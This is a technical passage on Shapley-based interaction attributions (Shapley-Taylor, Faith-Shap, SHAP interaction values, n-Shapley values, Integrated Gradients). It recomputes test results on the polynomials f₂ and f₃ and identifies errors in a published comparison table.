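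For f₂, the index returns −0.200, 0.167 and −0.143 for the pairs, all correct. For single features it returns the Shapley values 0.483, −0.505 and 0.262 instead of the coefficients 0.500, −0.333 and 0.250. Each Shapley value is the feature's own coefficient plus half of each of its pair coefficients, as the previous section showed.

The Shapley values alone sum to 0.240, the full output at (+1, +1, +1). The pair values sum to −0.176, so adding them makes the total 0.064 rather than 0.240. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) makes the general point that, since the single values already account for the whole output, the total can be right only if the values of the larger groups sum to zero.

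Each number in this list is correct by its own definition. A Shapley value measures how much a feature adds on average, including what it adds jointly with others. A pair value measures how much two features' effects depend on each other. The two overlap, and the index does not justify the test's convention of using both as coefficients of one polynomial.

### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index so that its values do add up. The user first chooses the order of the explanation, k. A group with fewer than k features gets its joint effect when nothing else is present, Δ_S v(∅). A group with exactly k features gets an average over all orders of arrival, where T contains the features that arrive before every member of the group. For these groups, the formula is

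I_k(S) = (k/n) Σ Δ_S v(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

where C(n − 1, |T|) is the number of ways to choose |T| items from n − 1.

In a second-order explanation of f₂, feature 1 gets v({1}) − v(∅) = 0.500, and the same calculation gives −0.333 for feature 2 and 0.250 for feature 3. For the pair of features 1 and 2, the formula weights the joint effect without feature 3 by 2/3 and the joint effect with it by 1/3, because feature 3 comes before both of the others in a third of all orders. Both joint effects are −0.200, so their weighted average is too, and all six coefficients in the explanation are correct.

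The index keeps the linearity, symmetry and no-effect properties and adds efficiency, so the values of all groups must sum to v(all features) − v(∅). Many indices have these four properties, so Dhamdhere and colleagues add the interaction distribution axiom. It applies to a function that equals c if all the features in a group are present and 0 otherwise. In an explanation of order k, any smaller part of that group with fewer than k features must get zero. In a second-order explanation of c·z₁z₂, in 0/1 coding, neither feature can get any credit by itself, so the pair gets all of it. With k = 1, the axiom adds no constraint and the index is the Shapley value.

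The name comes from the Taylor series. Suppose we keep each feature of f₂ independently with probability p. The expected output is

0.417p − 0.176p².

The expansion of this around p = 0 has a first-order term of 0.417 at p = 1, which is the sum of the three single values. The remainder is −0.176, the sum of the pair values. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that the index always assigns the ordinary terms of the series to groups smaller than k and divides the remainder among groups of size k.

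Their main argument for the index is that an explanation should account for the output exactly. They say the Shapley interaction index exaggerates joint effects or gives them signs that look wrong because it doesn't meet this requirement. All their examples of this contain joint effects of three or more features, and they note that the two indices give pairs the same values when a function has no such effects.

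### Faith-Shap

Faith-Shap starts from curve fitting, as LIME does. Tsai and colleagues look for numbers E(T), one for each group of up to ℓ features and one for the empty set, that minimise

Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − (sum of E(T) over the groups T contained in S, with |T| ≤ ℓ) ]².

They set the weights to

μ(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ]

and require an exact match when all features are present and when none are. These are the Kernel SHAP weights, so the fit returns Shapley values when ℓ = 1. Other weights give other indices of the same family. Tsai and colleagues prove that exactly one member of the family satisfies the pair and group versions of linearity, symmetry, the no-effect property and efficiency. Their index therefore needs no additional rule about how to distribute joint effects. It only has to be the result of such a fit.

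It should recover the coefficients of f₂ exactly. A second-order fit has seven unknowns and, as with LIME on f₁, the true coefficients make every error zero, so the weights don't matter. The closed formula of Tsai and colleagues gives the same result. It assigns each group its Möbius coefficient plus a correction that depends only on the Möbius coefficients of groups with more than ℓ features, which are zero here because ℓ = 2 and the polynomial is second-order.

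Zhang and colleagues write that they are unsure whether Faith-Shap can compute exact coefficients for higher-order functions, since products of 0/1 variables are correlated. The correlation does not distort the coefficients as long as the order of the explanation is at least that of the function, because the explanation then fits the function exactly and leaves no error to be distributed among the correlated terms.

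The same argument applies to LIME. Zhang and colleagues note that LIME's surrogate could easily include higher-order terms. With pair terms, no penalty and no cap on the number of terms, the surrogate recovers f₂ exactly under any kernel that gives positive weight to at least seven of the eight inputs. So LIME misses all eight outputs of f₂ and Faith-Shap matches all eight because their explanations differ in order, not because one fitting procedure is better.

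Tsai and colleagues argue for their index with an example about a team of up to 11 people. A person working alone achieves nothing. In a larger team, each member adds 1 unit, and each pair of members costs 0.1 units because they may not cooperate. Tsai and colleagues would expect a value of about 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair. The second-order indices return:

| | Each person | Each pair |
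|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley-Taylor index assigns each person the output they would produce alone, which is zero, so it must divide the team's whole output among the pairs, which makes each pair look helpful.

However, the example is not evidence about second-order functions, because the rule that one person alone achieves nothing creates joint effects among three or more people. Without that rule, the function has order two, and both Faith-Shap and the Shapley-Taylor index return exactly 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair. The Shapley interaction index also returns −0.1 for each pair, but it returns 0.5 for each person, because every person belongs to ten pairs and loses half of 0.1 for each.

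The next table compares the three definitions. In the last row, each of the other features is again present with probability p. All three indices average the pair's joint effect over values of p from 0 to 1, but they weight those values differently.

| | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What singles it out | recursive axiom | interaction distribution axiom | best weighted fit |
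| Values sum to the change in output | no | yes | yes |
| Value of a single feature (second order) | Shapley value | effect when added first | coefficient in the fit |
| Weight of p in a pair's value | 1 | 2(1 − p) | 6p(1 − p) |

The Shapley-Taylor index gives the most weight to cases where few other features are present, and Faith-Shap to cases where about half of them are. This makes no difference for f₂, because its joint effects do not depend on p.

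### The published results for f₂

Zhang and colleagues give the Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap, Harmonica and Low-degree check marks at all eight inputs. The calculations above confirm this for the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap.

Harmonica and Low-degree estimate the ±1 coefficients directly, so they need neither a baseline nor a correction for overlap. As with f₁, Low-degree's averages are exact if they use all eight inputs equally often. Without its penalty, Harmonica's regression recovers the coefficients exactly from any seven of the eight inputs. With all eight inputs, a penalty of strength λ again moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/16, and the smallest in magnitude, −1/7, becomes zero when λ reaches 2.29.

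Zhang and colleagues describe all four methods as consistent and efficient on f₂. They call a method consistent if it returns the same surrogate whichever input it explains, and efficient if the surrogate matches the model at that input. They prove that no method can be both for every model if its surrogates have to be simpler than the models, because a single surrogate that matches the model at every input is the model. A second-order explanation can satisfy both conditions on f₂ because f₂ is itself a second-order polynomial.

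The Shapley-Taylor index gives the same coefficients when we explain (+1, −1, +1) instead, still with a baseline of 0. Feature 2 now gets +0.333 and the pair of features 1 and 2 gets +0.200. Dividing these contributions by x₂ = −1 and x₁x₂ = −1 gives coefficients of −0.333 and −0.200, as before. SHAP's surrogate, by contrast, changed with the input.

The published row for the Shapley interaction index is different from what its definition gives:

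| x₁, x₂, x₃ | f₂ | Interaction index, as published | Interaction index, standard definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −0.593 | −0.329 | −0.417 |
| −1, −1, +1 | −0.140 | +0.171 | +0.060 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −0.574 | −0.995 | −0.740 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −0.693 | −0.781 | −0.836 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +0.474 | +0.671 | +0.617 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1.593 | +1.505 | +1.760 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −0.307 | −0.395 | −0.507 |
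| +1, +1, +1 | +0.240 | +0.152 | +0.064 |
| Exact matches | | 0 | 0 |
| Root mean squared error | | 0.228 | 0.173 |

The last column is a recomputation from the formula for I(S) with removed features set to 0. To find out what produced the published row, we can work backwards, because eight outputs determine all the coefficients of a function of three two-valued variables. Multiplying each published number by x₁x₂ and averaging gives −0.100. Doing this for every term gives the surrogate

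0.483x₁ − 0.505x₂ + 0.262x₃ − 0.100x₁x₂ + 0.083x₁x₃ − 0.071x₂x₃,

which reproduces the row at all eight inputs. The single-feature coefficients are the uncorrected Shapley values, and the pair coefficients are exactly half of what they should be. The paper does not say how its authors calculated the row.

Halving the pair values fixes neither problem. The single-feature values still contain half of each pair term, and the pair coefficients are now wrong too, so the error rises from 0.173 to 0.228. Both versions still have smaller errors than the first-order surrogates of LIME (0.297) and SHAP (0.344).

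Zhang and colleagues say the eight misses occur because the index isn't efficient. That explains the miss at (+1, +1, +1), the input being explained, but efficiency doesn't guarantee a match at the six inputs where only some features are +1. SHAP is efficient and still misses seven of the eight outputs. The overlap between single and pair values accounts for all the misses under the standard definition, and the overlap and the halving together account for all the published ones.

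### SHAP interaction values

Halving the pair values is correct if we also count them twice and correct the single values. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, do this in their SHAP interaction values. They arrange the values in a square table with one row and one column per feature. Away from the diagonal, each entry is half of the pair's Shapley interaction index:

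Φᵢⱼ = I({i, j}) / 2.

Since Φᵢⱼ and Φⱼᵢ are equal, the pair's full value appears in the table as two halves. On the diagonal, Lundberg and colleagues put what is left of the feature's Shapley value, which they call its main effect:

Φᵢᵢ = φᵢ − (sum of Φᵢⱼ over all other features j).

For f₂ the table is as follows:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.500 | −0.100 | 0.083 | 0.483 |
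| Feature 2 | −0.100 | −0.333 | −0.071 | −0.505 |
| Feature 3 | 0.083 | −0.071 | 0.250 | 0.262 |

The diagonal of the SHAP interaction table contains the three linear coefficients of f₂. Adding the two entries for each pair gives the pair coefficients, −0.200, 0.167 and −0.143. Each row sums to a Shapley value, and the whole table sums to 0.240. SHAP interaction values therefore recover f₂ completely, although they use the same index that fails in the published test.

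If we take the row totals as the single-feature coefficients and count each entry above the diagonal once, we get exactly the surrogate reconstructed above. The published row may have come from this calculation, though this is only a guess. If so, the row mixes two definitions, each of which is sound by itself.

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) keeps this definition and describes it as the first local approach to interactions that goes beyond listing a tree's decision paths. Lundberg and colleagues also found a fast way to compute the table for tree-based models. By the recursive axiom, Φᵢⱼ is half the difference between feature i's SHAP values with feature j present and with it absent, so they run their fast SHAP algorithm for trees twice per feature j instead of going through every set of features.

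### The general correction: n-Shapley values

Lundberg and colleagues compute main effects by subtracting the pair terms from the single-feature values. A third-order explanation would also have to subtract the joint effects of three features from both the single-feature and the pair values. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) derive the correction for any order and call the results n-Shapley values.

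They start from the Shapley values and raise the order of the explanation one step at a time. At step n, each group of exactly n features gets its Shapley interaction index. Each smaller group S keeps its previous value plus a correction:

Φⁿ(S) = Φⁿ⁻¹(S) + B₍ₙ₋|S|₎ × (sum of I(R) over all groups R of n features that contain S).

The factors B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0, B₄ = −1/30 and so on are the Bernoulli numbers. Bordt and von Luxburg show that these are exactly the factors that keep the total equal to the model's output at every step.

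For feature 2 of f₂, the step from n = 1 to n = 2 subtracts half of its two pair values:

−0.505 − ½(−0.200 − 0.143) = −0.333.

This equals the diagonal entry in the table above. In general, the 2-Shapley values are the SHAP interaction values with each pair's two halves added together. A further step would change nothing, because the interaction index of all three features is zero for f₂. If we continue until n equals the number of features, the result is always the list of Möbius coefficients.

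Bordt and von Luxburg also prove a recovery result for functions that are sums of parts, each depending on at most n features. Statisticians call such a function a generalized additive model of order n. Its parts can have any shape, so squared terms are allowed. If removing a feature means drawing replacement values from the features' overall distribution, then n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap, all with order n, return identical values that add up to the model's output. The case n = 1 explains why SHAP can recover a curved effect of a single feature.

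By the theorem, a function has at least one valid split into parts, but it usually has several. Pay is the product of rate and hours, so we could treat it as a single joint term. With the average employee as the baseline, all three methods return 350 dollars for the rate, 100 for the hours and 50 for the pair. With a baseline of zero, they return 0, 0 and 1,200. We can recover the product's coefficient from either result by dividing the pair's value by the product of the two features' distances from the baseline: 50 / (10 × 5) = 1 and 1,200 / (30 × 40) = 1. The single-feature values change with the baseline because expanding the product around a nonzero baseline produces linear terms.

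### Writing removal as −1

The same thing happens to f₂ if we follow the definition by Zhang and colleagues and let −1 stand for a removed feature. The Shapley-Taylor value of feature 2 is then its effect when features 1 and 3 are both −1:

−0.574 − (−0.593) = 0.019.

The pair of features 1 and 2 gets −0.307 − 0.474 + 0.574 − 0.593 = −0.800. This value and the other four are the coefficients of f₂ in 0/1 coding, which are the Möbius coefficients from the second section. Faith-Shap and the 2-Shapley values give the same results.

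None of these six numbers matches its coefficient in the formula for f₂, but the surrogate is still perfect if we multiply them by 0/1 variables and add the output with everything removed. At (−1, +1, +1), it gives −0.593 + 0.019 + 0.452 − 0.571 = −0.693, the correct value. If we multiply them by the −1 and +1 values instead, the root mean squared error is 1.28. The check marks for the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap therefore require either a baseline of 0 or a surrogate in 0/1 coding. Harmonica and Low-degree return the ±1 coefficients directly, even though they also evaluate the model only at −1 and +1.

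The baseline matters more for the uncorrected interaction index. The table shows root mean squared errors over the eight inputs, with the surrogate's coding matched to the baseline.

| Method | Removed = 0 | Removed = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.344 | 0.345 |
| Shapley interaction index, uncorrected | 0.173 | 0.493 |
| SHAP interaction values, 2-Shapley values | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap | 0 | 0 |

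With a baseline of −1, the uncorrected index does worse than SHAP, which has no pair terms. The pair coefficients are four times as large in 0/1 coding, so counting them twice causes a larger error.

Bordt and von Luxburg show that this link between removal and coefficients is general. Every way of removing features that depends only on the values of the features we keep corresponds to exactly one way of splitting the function into parts, and vice versa. Replacing features with 0 corresponds to the ±1 formula for f₂, and replacing them with −1 corresponds to the 0/1 formula.

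In an example from Lundberg and colleagues, a model predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both a fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. How much of this risk is attributed to the interaction depends on what removing a symptom means. If it means that the patient doesn't have the symptom, the interaction gets all 80 points and the single symptoms get none. Suppose instead that it means averaging over patients, and that half of them have a fever, half have a cough, and the two are independent. The expected risk is then 20 with neither symptom known, 40 with one known to be present, and 80 with both. Fever and cough get 20 points each, and their interaction gets 80 − 40 − 40 + 20 = 20, a third of the increase from 20 to 80.

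When features are correlated, removing them with the conditional distribution can also create interactions that the model does not contain. Bordt and von Luxburg show that their recovery result then needs the features to be independent. For the 50-year-old in the third section's wage model, which ignores age, the expected value of the experience term was 24 dollars with nothing known, and 30 dollars with age known, experience known or both. The joint effect is therefore

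30 − 30 − 30 + 24 = −6.

A second-order explanation gives 6 dollars to experience, 6 to age and −6 to the pair. The values sum to the correct total of 6 dollars, but the model is linear and does not use age.

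## What happens when the polynomial has a higher order than the explanation?

When a polynomial has a higher order than the explanation, the explanation has no separate number for some of the polynomial's terms, and methods differ in how they handle those terms. The second-order test on f₂ cannot show these differences, because a second-order explanation has a separate number for every term of f₂.

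Zhang and colleagues also tested a third-order function,

f₃ = x₁/2 − x₂/3 + x₃/4 − x₁x₂/5 + x₁x₃/6 − x₂x₃/7 + x₁x₂x₃/8,

which is f₂ plus a term that joins all three features. However, they gave the interaction methods third-order explanations this time, so the orders matched again. The second-order explanations of f₃ below are calculated here from the definitions of the methods.

### Where the three-way term goes

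As before, we explain the input (+1, +1, +1) and replace removed features with 0. The new term, c·x₁x₂x₃ with c = 1/8, then adds c to the output if all three features are present and nothing otherwise. The joint effect of features 1 and 2 from this term is therefore 0 without feature 3 and c with it. How much of c a pair gets depends on how much weight the method gives to the case where the third feature is present:

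- The Shapley interaction index treats the pair as one player. The third feature arrives before this player half of the time, so the pair gets c/2.
- The Shapley-Taylor index counts only the orders in which the third feature comes before both of the others. This happens a third of the time, so the pair gets c/3.
- Faith-Shap weights the probability p that the third feature is present by 6p(1 − p). The average of p under these weights is 1/2, so the pair gets c/2.

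The values for single features follow from the rules in the previous section. The Shapley interaction index gives each feature its Shapley value, c/3. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each feature its effect when added first, which is 0. Faith-Shap's values must sum to c, and the three pairs total 3c/2, so the three single features must total −c/2, or −c/6 each.

Low-degree and Harmonica (without its penalty) instead fit their explanations to the polynomial's values at the eight inputs, coded as ±1 and weighted equally. The product x₁x₂x₃ is uncorrelated with every lower-order term on these inputs, so leaving it out doesn't change the other coefficients.

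| Method | Added to each pair | Added to each single feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | c/2 | c/3 | 5c/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | c/3 | 0 | c |
| Faith-Shap | c/2 | −c/6 | c |
| Equal-weight fit in ±1 coding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The published formulas give the same fractions. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that in an explanation of order k, a term joining t features is divided equally among its groups of k features, so each of the three pairs here gets one third. The closed formula of Tsai and colleagues says that if t is larger than the order ℓ of the explanation, Faith-Shap gives each group S within the term the following share of its coefficient:

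(−1)^(ℓ − |S|) × |S|/(ℓ + |S|) × C(ℓ, |S|) × C(t − 1, ℓ) / C(t + ℓ − 1, ℓ + |S|).

With t = 3 and ℓ = 2, this is 2/4 × 1 × 1/1 = 1/2 for a pair and −1/3 × 2 × 1/4 = −1/6 for a single feature.

SHAP interaction values correct the overlap in the Shapley interaction index. They also give 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each single feature, since 1/3 − ½(1/2 + 1/2) = −1/6. These values match Faith-Shap's, but the two methods differ for terms with four features, where SHAP interaction values give each pair 1/3 and Faith-Shap gives each pair 3/10.

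For f₃ the second-order explanations are:

| | f₃ | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Equal-weight fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.500 | 0.479 | 0.500 |
| Feature 2 | −0.333 | −0.463 | −0.333 | −0.354 | −0.333 |
| Feature 3 | 0.250 | 0.304 | 0.250 | 0.229 | 0.250 |
| Features 1 and 2 | −0.200 | −0.138 | −0.158 | −0.138 | −0.200 |
| Features 1 and 3 | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.167 |
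| Features 2 and 3 | −0.143 | −0.080 | −0.101 | −0.080 | −0.143 |
| Features 1, 2 and 3 | 0.125 | – | – | – | – |
| Output at (+1, +1, +1) | 0.365 | 0.377 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.240 |

The numbers for the Shapley interaction index also include the overlap from the previous section. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap match the output at the input they explain, but only by changing coefficients they recovered exactly for f₂. The equal-weight fit keeps all six coefficients but misses the output by 0.125.

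### The baseline changes the ranking

It also misses each of the other outputs by 0.125, and no second-order surrogate has a smaller root mean squared error over the eight inputs. Which of the other methods comes closest depends on the baseline. The table shows the errors, again with the surrogate's coding matched to the baseline.

| Method | Removed = 0 | Removed = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, uncorrected | 0.218 | 0.485 |
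| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.144 | 0.204 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.169 | 0.144 |

Shapley-Taylor is more accurate than Faith-Shap with a baseline of 0, but less accurate with a baseline of −1. With a baseline of 0, the surrogates again have to extrapolate to test inputs that contain a −1. Faith-Shap fits the eight combinations of 0 and 1 better (an error of 0.018, compared with 0.026 for Shapley-Taylor) but extrapolates less well.

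The fractions themselves also change with the baseline. If −1 stands for a removed feature, the three-way product in 0/1 coding is

x₁x₂x₃ = 8z₁z₂z₃ − 4(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + 2(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) − 1.

Faith-Shap adds half of the 8 to each pair coefficient, which cancels the −4, and subtracts a sixth of the 8 from each single-feature coefficient, which leaves 2 − 8/6 = 2/3. In ±1 coding, its surrogate for the product is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, with no pair terms. So the same method attributes the three-way term mainly to pairs with one baseline and entirely to single features with the other.

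An equal-weight fit does not depend on the coding in this way, although its coefficients may make it look as if it does. Tsai and colleagues derive the equal-weight fit in 0/1 coding and call it Faith-Banzhaf. It replaces z₁z₂z₃ with a polynomial that has coefficients of 1/2 on each pair and −1/4 on each single feature, plus a constant of 1/8. When we substitute this into the formula above, all the terms cancel, so the surrogate for x₁x₂x₃ is zero, as in ±1 coding.

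### The case for each rule

Dhamdhere and colleagues want the number for a small group to describe that group alone, which is why they proposed the interaction distribution axiom. The top order has to absorb the larger joint effects, so its numbers mix several effects, but the mixing decreases as the user asks for a higher order. They illustrate this with the function

z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + c·z₁z₂z₃,

where they would expect a value of 1 for each feature and c/3 for each pair. The Shapley-Taylor index returns exactly that. The Shapley interaction index returns c/2 for each pair, 3c/2 in total, and the exaggeration grows with the size of the term. For a product of n features, its pair values sum to n/2 times the coefficient.

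They also object to correcting the single-feature values by subtracting the pair effects, as the SHAP interaction values do. The paper gives each feature's corrected value as 1 − c/3, which is negative if c is larger than 3. This looks like an arithmetic error. The Shapley value is 1 + c/3 and the correction subtracts c/2, so the result should be 1 − c/6. Only this value makes the explanation sum to 3 + c, as the paper says it should. The objection still holds when c is larger than 6, because the corrected value is then negative. It also applies to Faith-Shap, which returns the same numbers for this function.

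Tsai and colleagues reply that the Shapley-Taylor index favours the largest groups too much. Besides the team in the previous section, they describe a family of 11 people who can each build a wind turbine. Each turbine earns 3 units, and building x turbines costs x + 2 log(x + 1). The family already owns one turbine, so there is no building cost if only one member takes part. The cost per turbine falls as more people join, so Tsai and colleagues expect positive pair effects.

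| | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 1.20 | 0.07 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 3 | −0.29 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.55 | −0.12 |

Only Faith-Shap gives pair values with the expected sign. The free first turbine makes each person look worth 3 units alone, so the Shapley-Taylor index has to assign negative pair values to bring the total down to 17.

Majority voting is an example that favours the Shapley-Taylor index over the Shapley interaction index. Suppose that three people vote and the output is 1 if at least two of them are in favour. The joint effect of any two votes is 1 if the third person is against, because the motion then needs both votes, and −1 if the third person is in favour, because either vote is then enough. The Shapley interaction index averages these effects to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this implausible, because it takes two votes to pass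 the motion. Their Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair 1/3 and each single voter 0.

Faith-Shap also gives each pair zero, and gives each voter 1/3, as if votes simply added up. However, its surrogate is closer to the true outputs, with a root mean squared error of 0.29 compared with 0.41 for Shapley-Taylor. The two sides disagree about what the attributions are for. Faith-Shap is the better choice here for predicting the output for other sets of features, and Shapley-Taylor is better for finding out whether a single vote has any effect on its own.

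The Shapley interaction index measures only how much the presence of one feature changes another's Shapley value. Its values don't depend on the order the user chooses for the explanation. Tsai and colleagues consider this a weakness because the values can't adapt to the feature groups included in the explanation, but it is a weakness only if we want to add the values up.

Zhang and colleagues think an explanation should get the terms it contains right and may leave out the rest. The equal-weight fit does this, and its coefficients don't change when the model gains a higher-order term or the user asks for a longer explanation. But the terms in the explanation don't add up to the output the user asked about.

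None of these rules can restore the missing information. Consider the function

60z₁z₂z₃ − 30(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + 10(z₁ + z₂ + z₃).

The function outputs 10 with one feature present, −10 with two, and 0 with none or all three. Its second-order Faith-Shap explanation is all zeros because the shares of the three-way term cancel the lower-order terms. We could therefore add this function to any model without changing that model's second-order explanation. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prove a general result of this kind for removal with the conditional distribution. We can reliably use a Faith-Shap explanation of order k to decide between hypotheses about a model only if no candidate model has joint effects of more than k features.

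### The published third-order table

Zhang and colleagues report that Faith-Shap, Low-degree and Harmonica match all eight outputs of f₃ with third-order explanations. The table below shows their results for the other four methods. LIME and SHAP again give first-order explanations.

| x₁, x₂, x₃ | f₃ | LIME | SHAP | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −0.718 | −0.417 | −0.365 | −0.485 | −0.718 |
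| −1, −1, +1 | −0.015 | +0.083 | +0.242 | +0.224 | +0.194 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −0.449 | −1.083 | −1.292 | −0.943 | −0.606 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −0.818 | −0.583 | −0.685 | −0.896 | −0.970 |
| +1, −1, −1 | +0.599 | +0.583 | +0.685 | +0.724 | +0.751 |
| +1, −1, +1 | +1.468 | +1.083 | +1.292 | +1.390 | +1.625 |
| +1, +1, −1 | −0.432 | −0.083 | −0.242 | −0.510 | −0.642 |
| +1, +1, +1 | +0.365 | +0.417 | +0.365 | +0.496 | +0.365 |
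| Exact matches | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Root mean squared error | | 0.322 | 0.352 | 0.225 | 0.152 |

The true output at (−1, +1, −1) is −0.449, but the paper prints +0.449. We can spot the error without evaluating the polynomial. Because f₃ has no constant term, its eight outputs must average zero, and they do so only with the minus sign. The check marks at this input must refer to the correct value, since a surrogate with the coefficients of f₃ returns −0.449.

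The LIME column is the same as for f₂ because the new term doesn't affect an equal-weight fit. The SHAP column again uses a baseline of 0, and each Shapley value is higher than for f₂ by 1/24, which is a third of the new coefficient.

The Shapley interaction index column has the same discrepancy as in the previous section. Working backwards from the eight outputs gives the Shapley values for the single features, half the correct index for each pair, and 0.125 for the three features together. With the full pair values, the error would be 0.179 instead of 0.225, but the surrogate would still get all eight outputs wrong because of the overlap.

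### Why Shapley-Taylor should pass

The last column conflicts with the definition of the Shapley-Taylor index. In a third-order explanation, each single feature and each pair gets its joint effect when nothing else is present, which is its Möbius coefficient. The group of all three features gets an average of its joint effect over the features that arrive before it. But there are no other features, so this is also the joint effect when nothing else is present:

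0.365 + 0.033 − 0.917 + 0.226 + 0.500 − 0.333 + 0.250 = 0.125, apart from rounding.

The explanation therefore contains all seven coefficients of f₃. This holds whenever the order of the explanation equals the function's number of features. Changing the baseline would not cause a failure either, as long as the surrogate's coding matches the new baseline.

To see what went wrong, we can again recover the surrogate from its published outputs:

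0.525x₁ − 0.463x₂ + 0.304x₃ − 0.200x₁x₂ + 0.167x₁x₃ − 0.143x₂x₃ + 0.176x₁x₂x₃.

The pair coefficients are correct, but the single-feature coefficients are the ordinary Shapley values, which already sum to the full output of 0.365. Adding the pair coefficients lowers the total by 0.176, and a three-way coefficient of 0.176 brings it back. Using Shapley values for the single features and choosing the three-way coefficient to make the explanation add up would therefore produce this row.

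This also explains the second check mark, at (−1, −1, −1). Flipping the signs of all three variables reverses the signs of the single-feature and three-way terms and leaves the pair terms unchanged. The pair terms are correct, so a surrogate that matches f₃ at (+1, +1, +1) must also match it at (−1, −1, −1).

The same table, including the sign error, appears in two versions of the paper. Zhang and colleagues describe these results as manual calculations, so their released code may not contain the calculation behind this row, but the definition is enough to correct the row. The main text says that only Faith-Shap, Harmonica and Low-degree succeed on the third-order function, but the Shapley-Taylor index also succeeds.

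Even after the correction, the index is open to a related criticism. Zhang and colleagues say that a method based on the Shapley-Taylor index is not truthful, meaning it is not the best possible surrogate of its order. They are right about second-order explanations of f₃, where each pair coefficient is off by 1/24, but the published third-order row is not evidence for their claim.

### Powers: Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value

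A term can also have a higher order in a different way, by multiplying features and raising one of them to a power. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value agree on both x₁x₂ and x₁x₂x₃, and with a baseline of zero they give each feature in x₁x₂x₃ a third of the product. They agree because the Shapley value is the average slope over all probabilities of keeping a feature, a result from the fourth section that Dhamdhere and colleagues trace to Guillermo Owen. For a polynomial without powers, averaging the slope over these probabilities is the same calculation as averaging it while the features move from the baseline to the input.

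For x₁²x₂ the two calculations differ. With a baseline of zero, when Integrated Gradients has moved a fraction t of the way to the input, the slope for feature 1 is 2t²x₁x₂ and the slope for feature 2 is t²x₁². The average of t² between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Multiplying the average slopes by x₁ and x₂ gives

⅔x₁²x₂ for feature 1 and ⅓x₁²x₂ for feature 2.

The Shapley value splits a term with two features equally between them, because removing either one makes the whole term zero. For example, a car's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared, so a 1,000-kilogram car moving at 20 metres per second has 200 kilojoules. Integrated Gradients attributes 133 kilojoules to speed and 67 to mass, while the Shapley value attributes 100 to each.

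We can understand the first result by writing the term as x₁ · x₁ · x₂. If the two copies of x₁ were separate features, the Shapley value would give each of the three factors a third, so x₁ would receive two thirds. Integrated Gradients therefore splits the term's value equally among its factors, whereas the Shapley value splits it equally among the distinct features.

Integrated Hessians extends this rule to pairs by applying Integrated Gradients to its own attributions. *Distributing Synergy Functions* gives the result for any product of powers. If feature i has the exponent mᵢ and the exponents sum to M, the shares of the term are

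mᵢ²/M² for feature i and 2mᵢmⱼ/M² for the pair of features i and j.

For x₁²x₂, Integrated Hessians gives 4/9 to feature 1, 1/9 to feature 2 and 4/9 to the pair. For the plain product x₁x₂, it gives 1/4 to each feature and only 1/2 to the pair, so it would fail the second-order test on f₂. *Distributing Synergy Functions* proposes an augmented version that first assigns the effects of single features and pairs directly, and uses these shares only for terms with three or more features. This version would pass the test on f₂. In a second-order explanation of f₃, it would give 2/9 of the three-way term to each pair and 1/9 to each single feature, which differs from the allocations above.

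The difference between the two methods is larger if we use the values from the test by Zhang and colleagues, with −1 for removed features and +1 for kept ones. Since x₁² is 1 at both values, removing feature 1 never changes x₁²x₂, so the Shapley value gives 0 to feature 1 and the whole change of 2 to feature 2. Integrated Gradients gives 4/3 to feature 1 and 2/3 to feature 2, because its path from −1 to +1 passes through values where x₁² is less than 1, and a removal-based method never runs the model at those values.

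## How many model evaluations does recovery take?

The calculations on f₁, f₂ and f₃ used each function's output for all 8 groups of its three features. With 30 features there are 2³⁰ groups, or about 1.07 billion, so a model that handles a thousand inputs per second would need over twelve days for a single explanation. Practical tools therefore run the model on a sample of the groups and estimate the attributions from those outputs.

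Estimating from a sample adds a second source of error. A method can miss a coefficient because it targets a different number, as SHAP does on f₂, or because the sample is too small to estimate the target accurately. More model evaluations reduce only the second kind of error.

### KernelSHAP

The Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted linear fit to all the outputs. KernelSHAP runs the same fit on a sample:

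1. Run the model with all features kept and with all features removed. The difference is the total that the attributions must add up to.
2. Draw other groups of features at random, favouring very small and very large ones.
3. Run the model on each of these groups, with the remaining features removed.
4. Fit a linear function to the outputs by least squares, with the condition that its coefficients sum to the total from step 1. These coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

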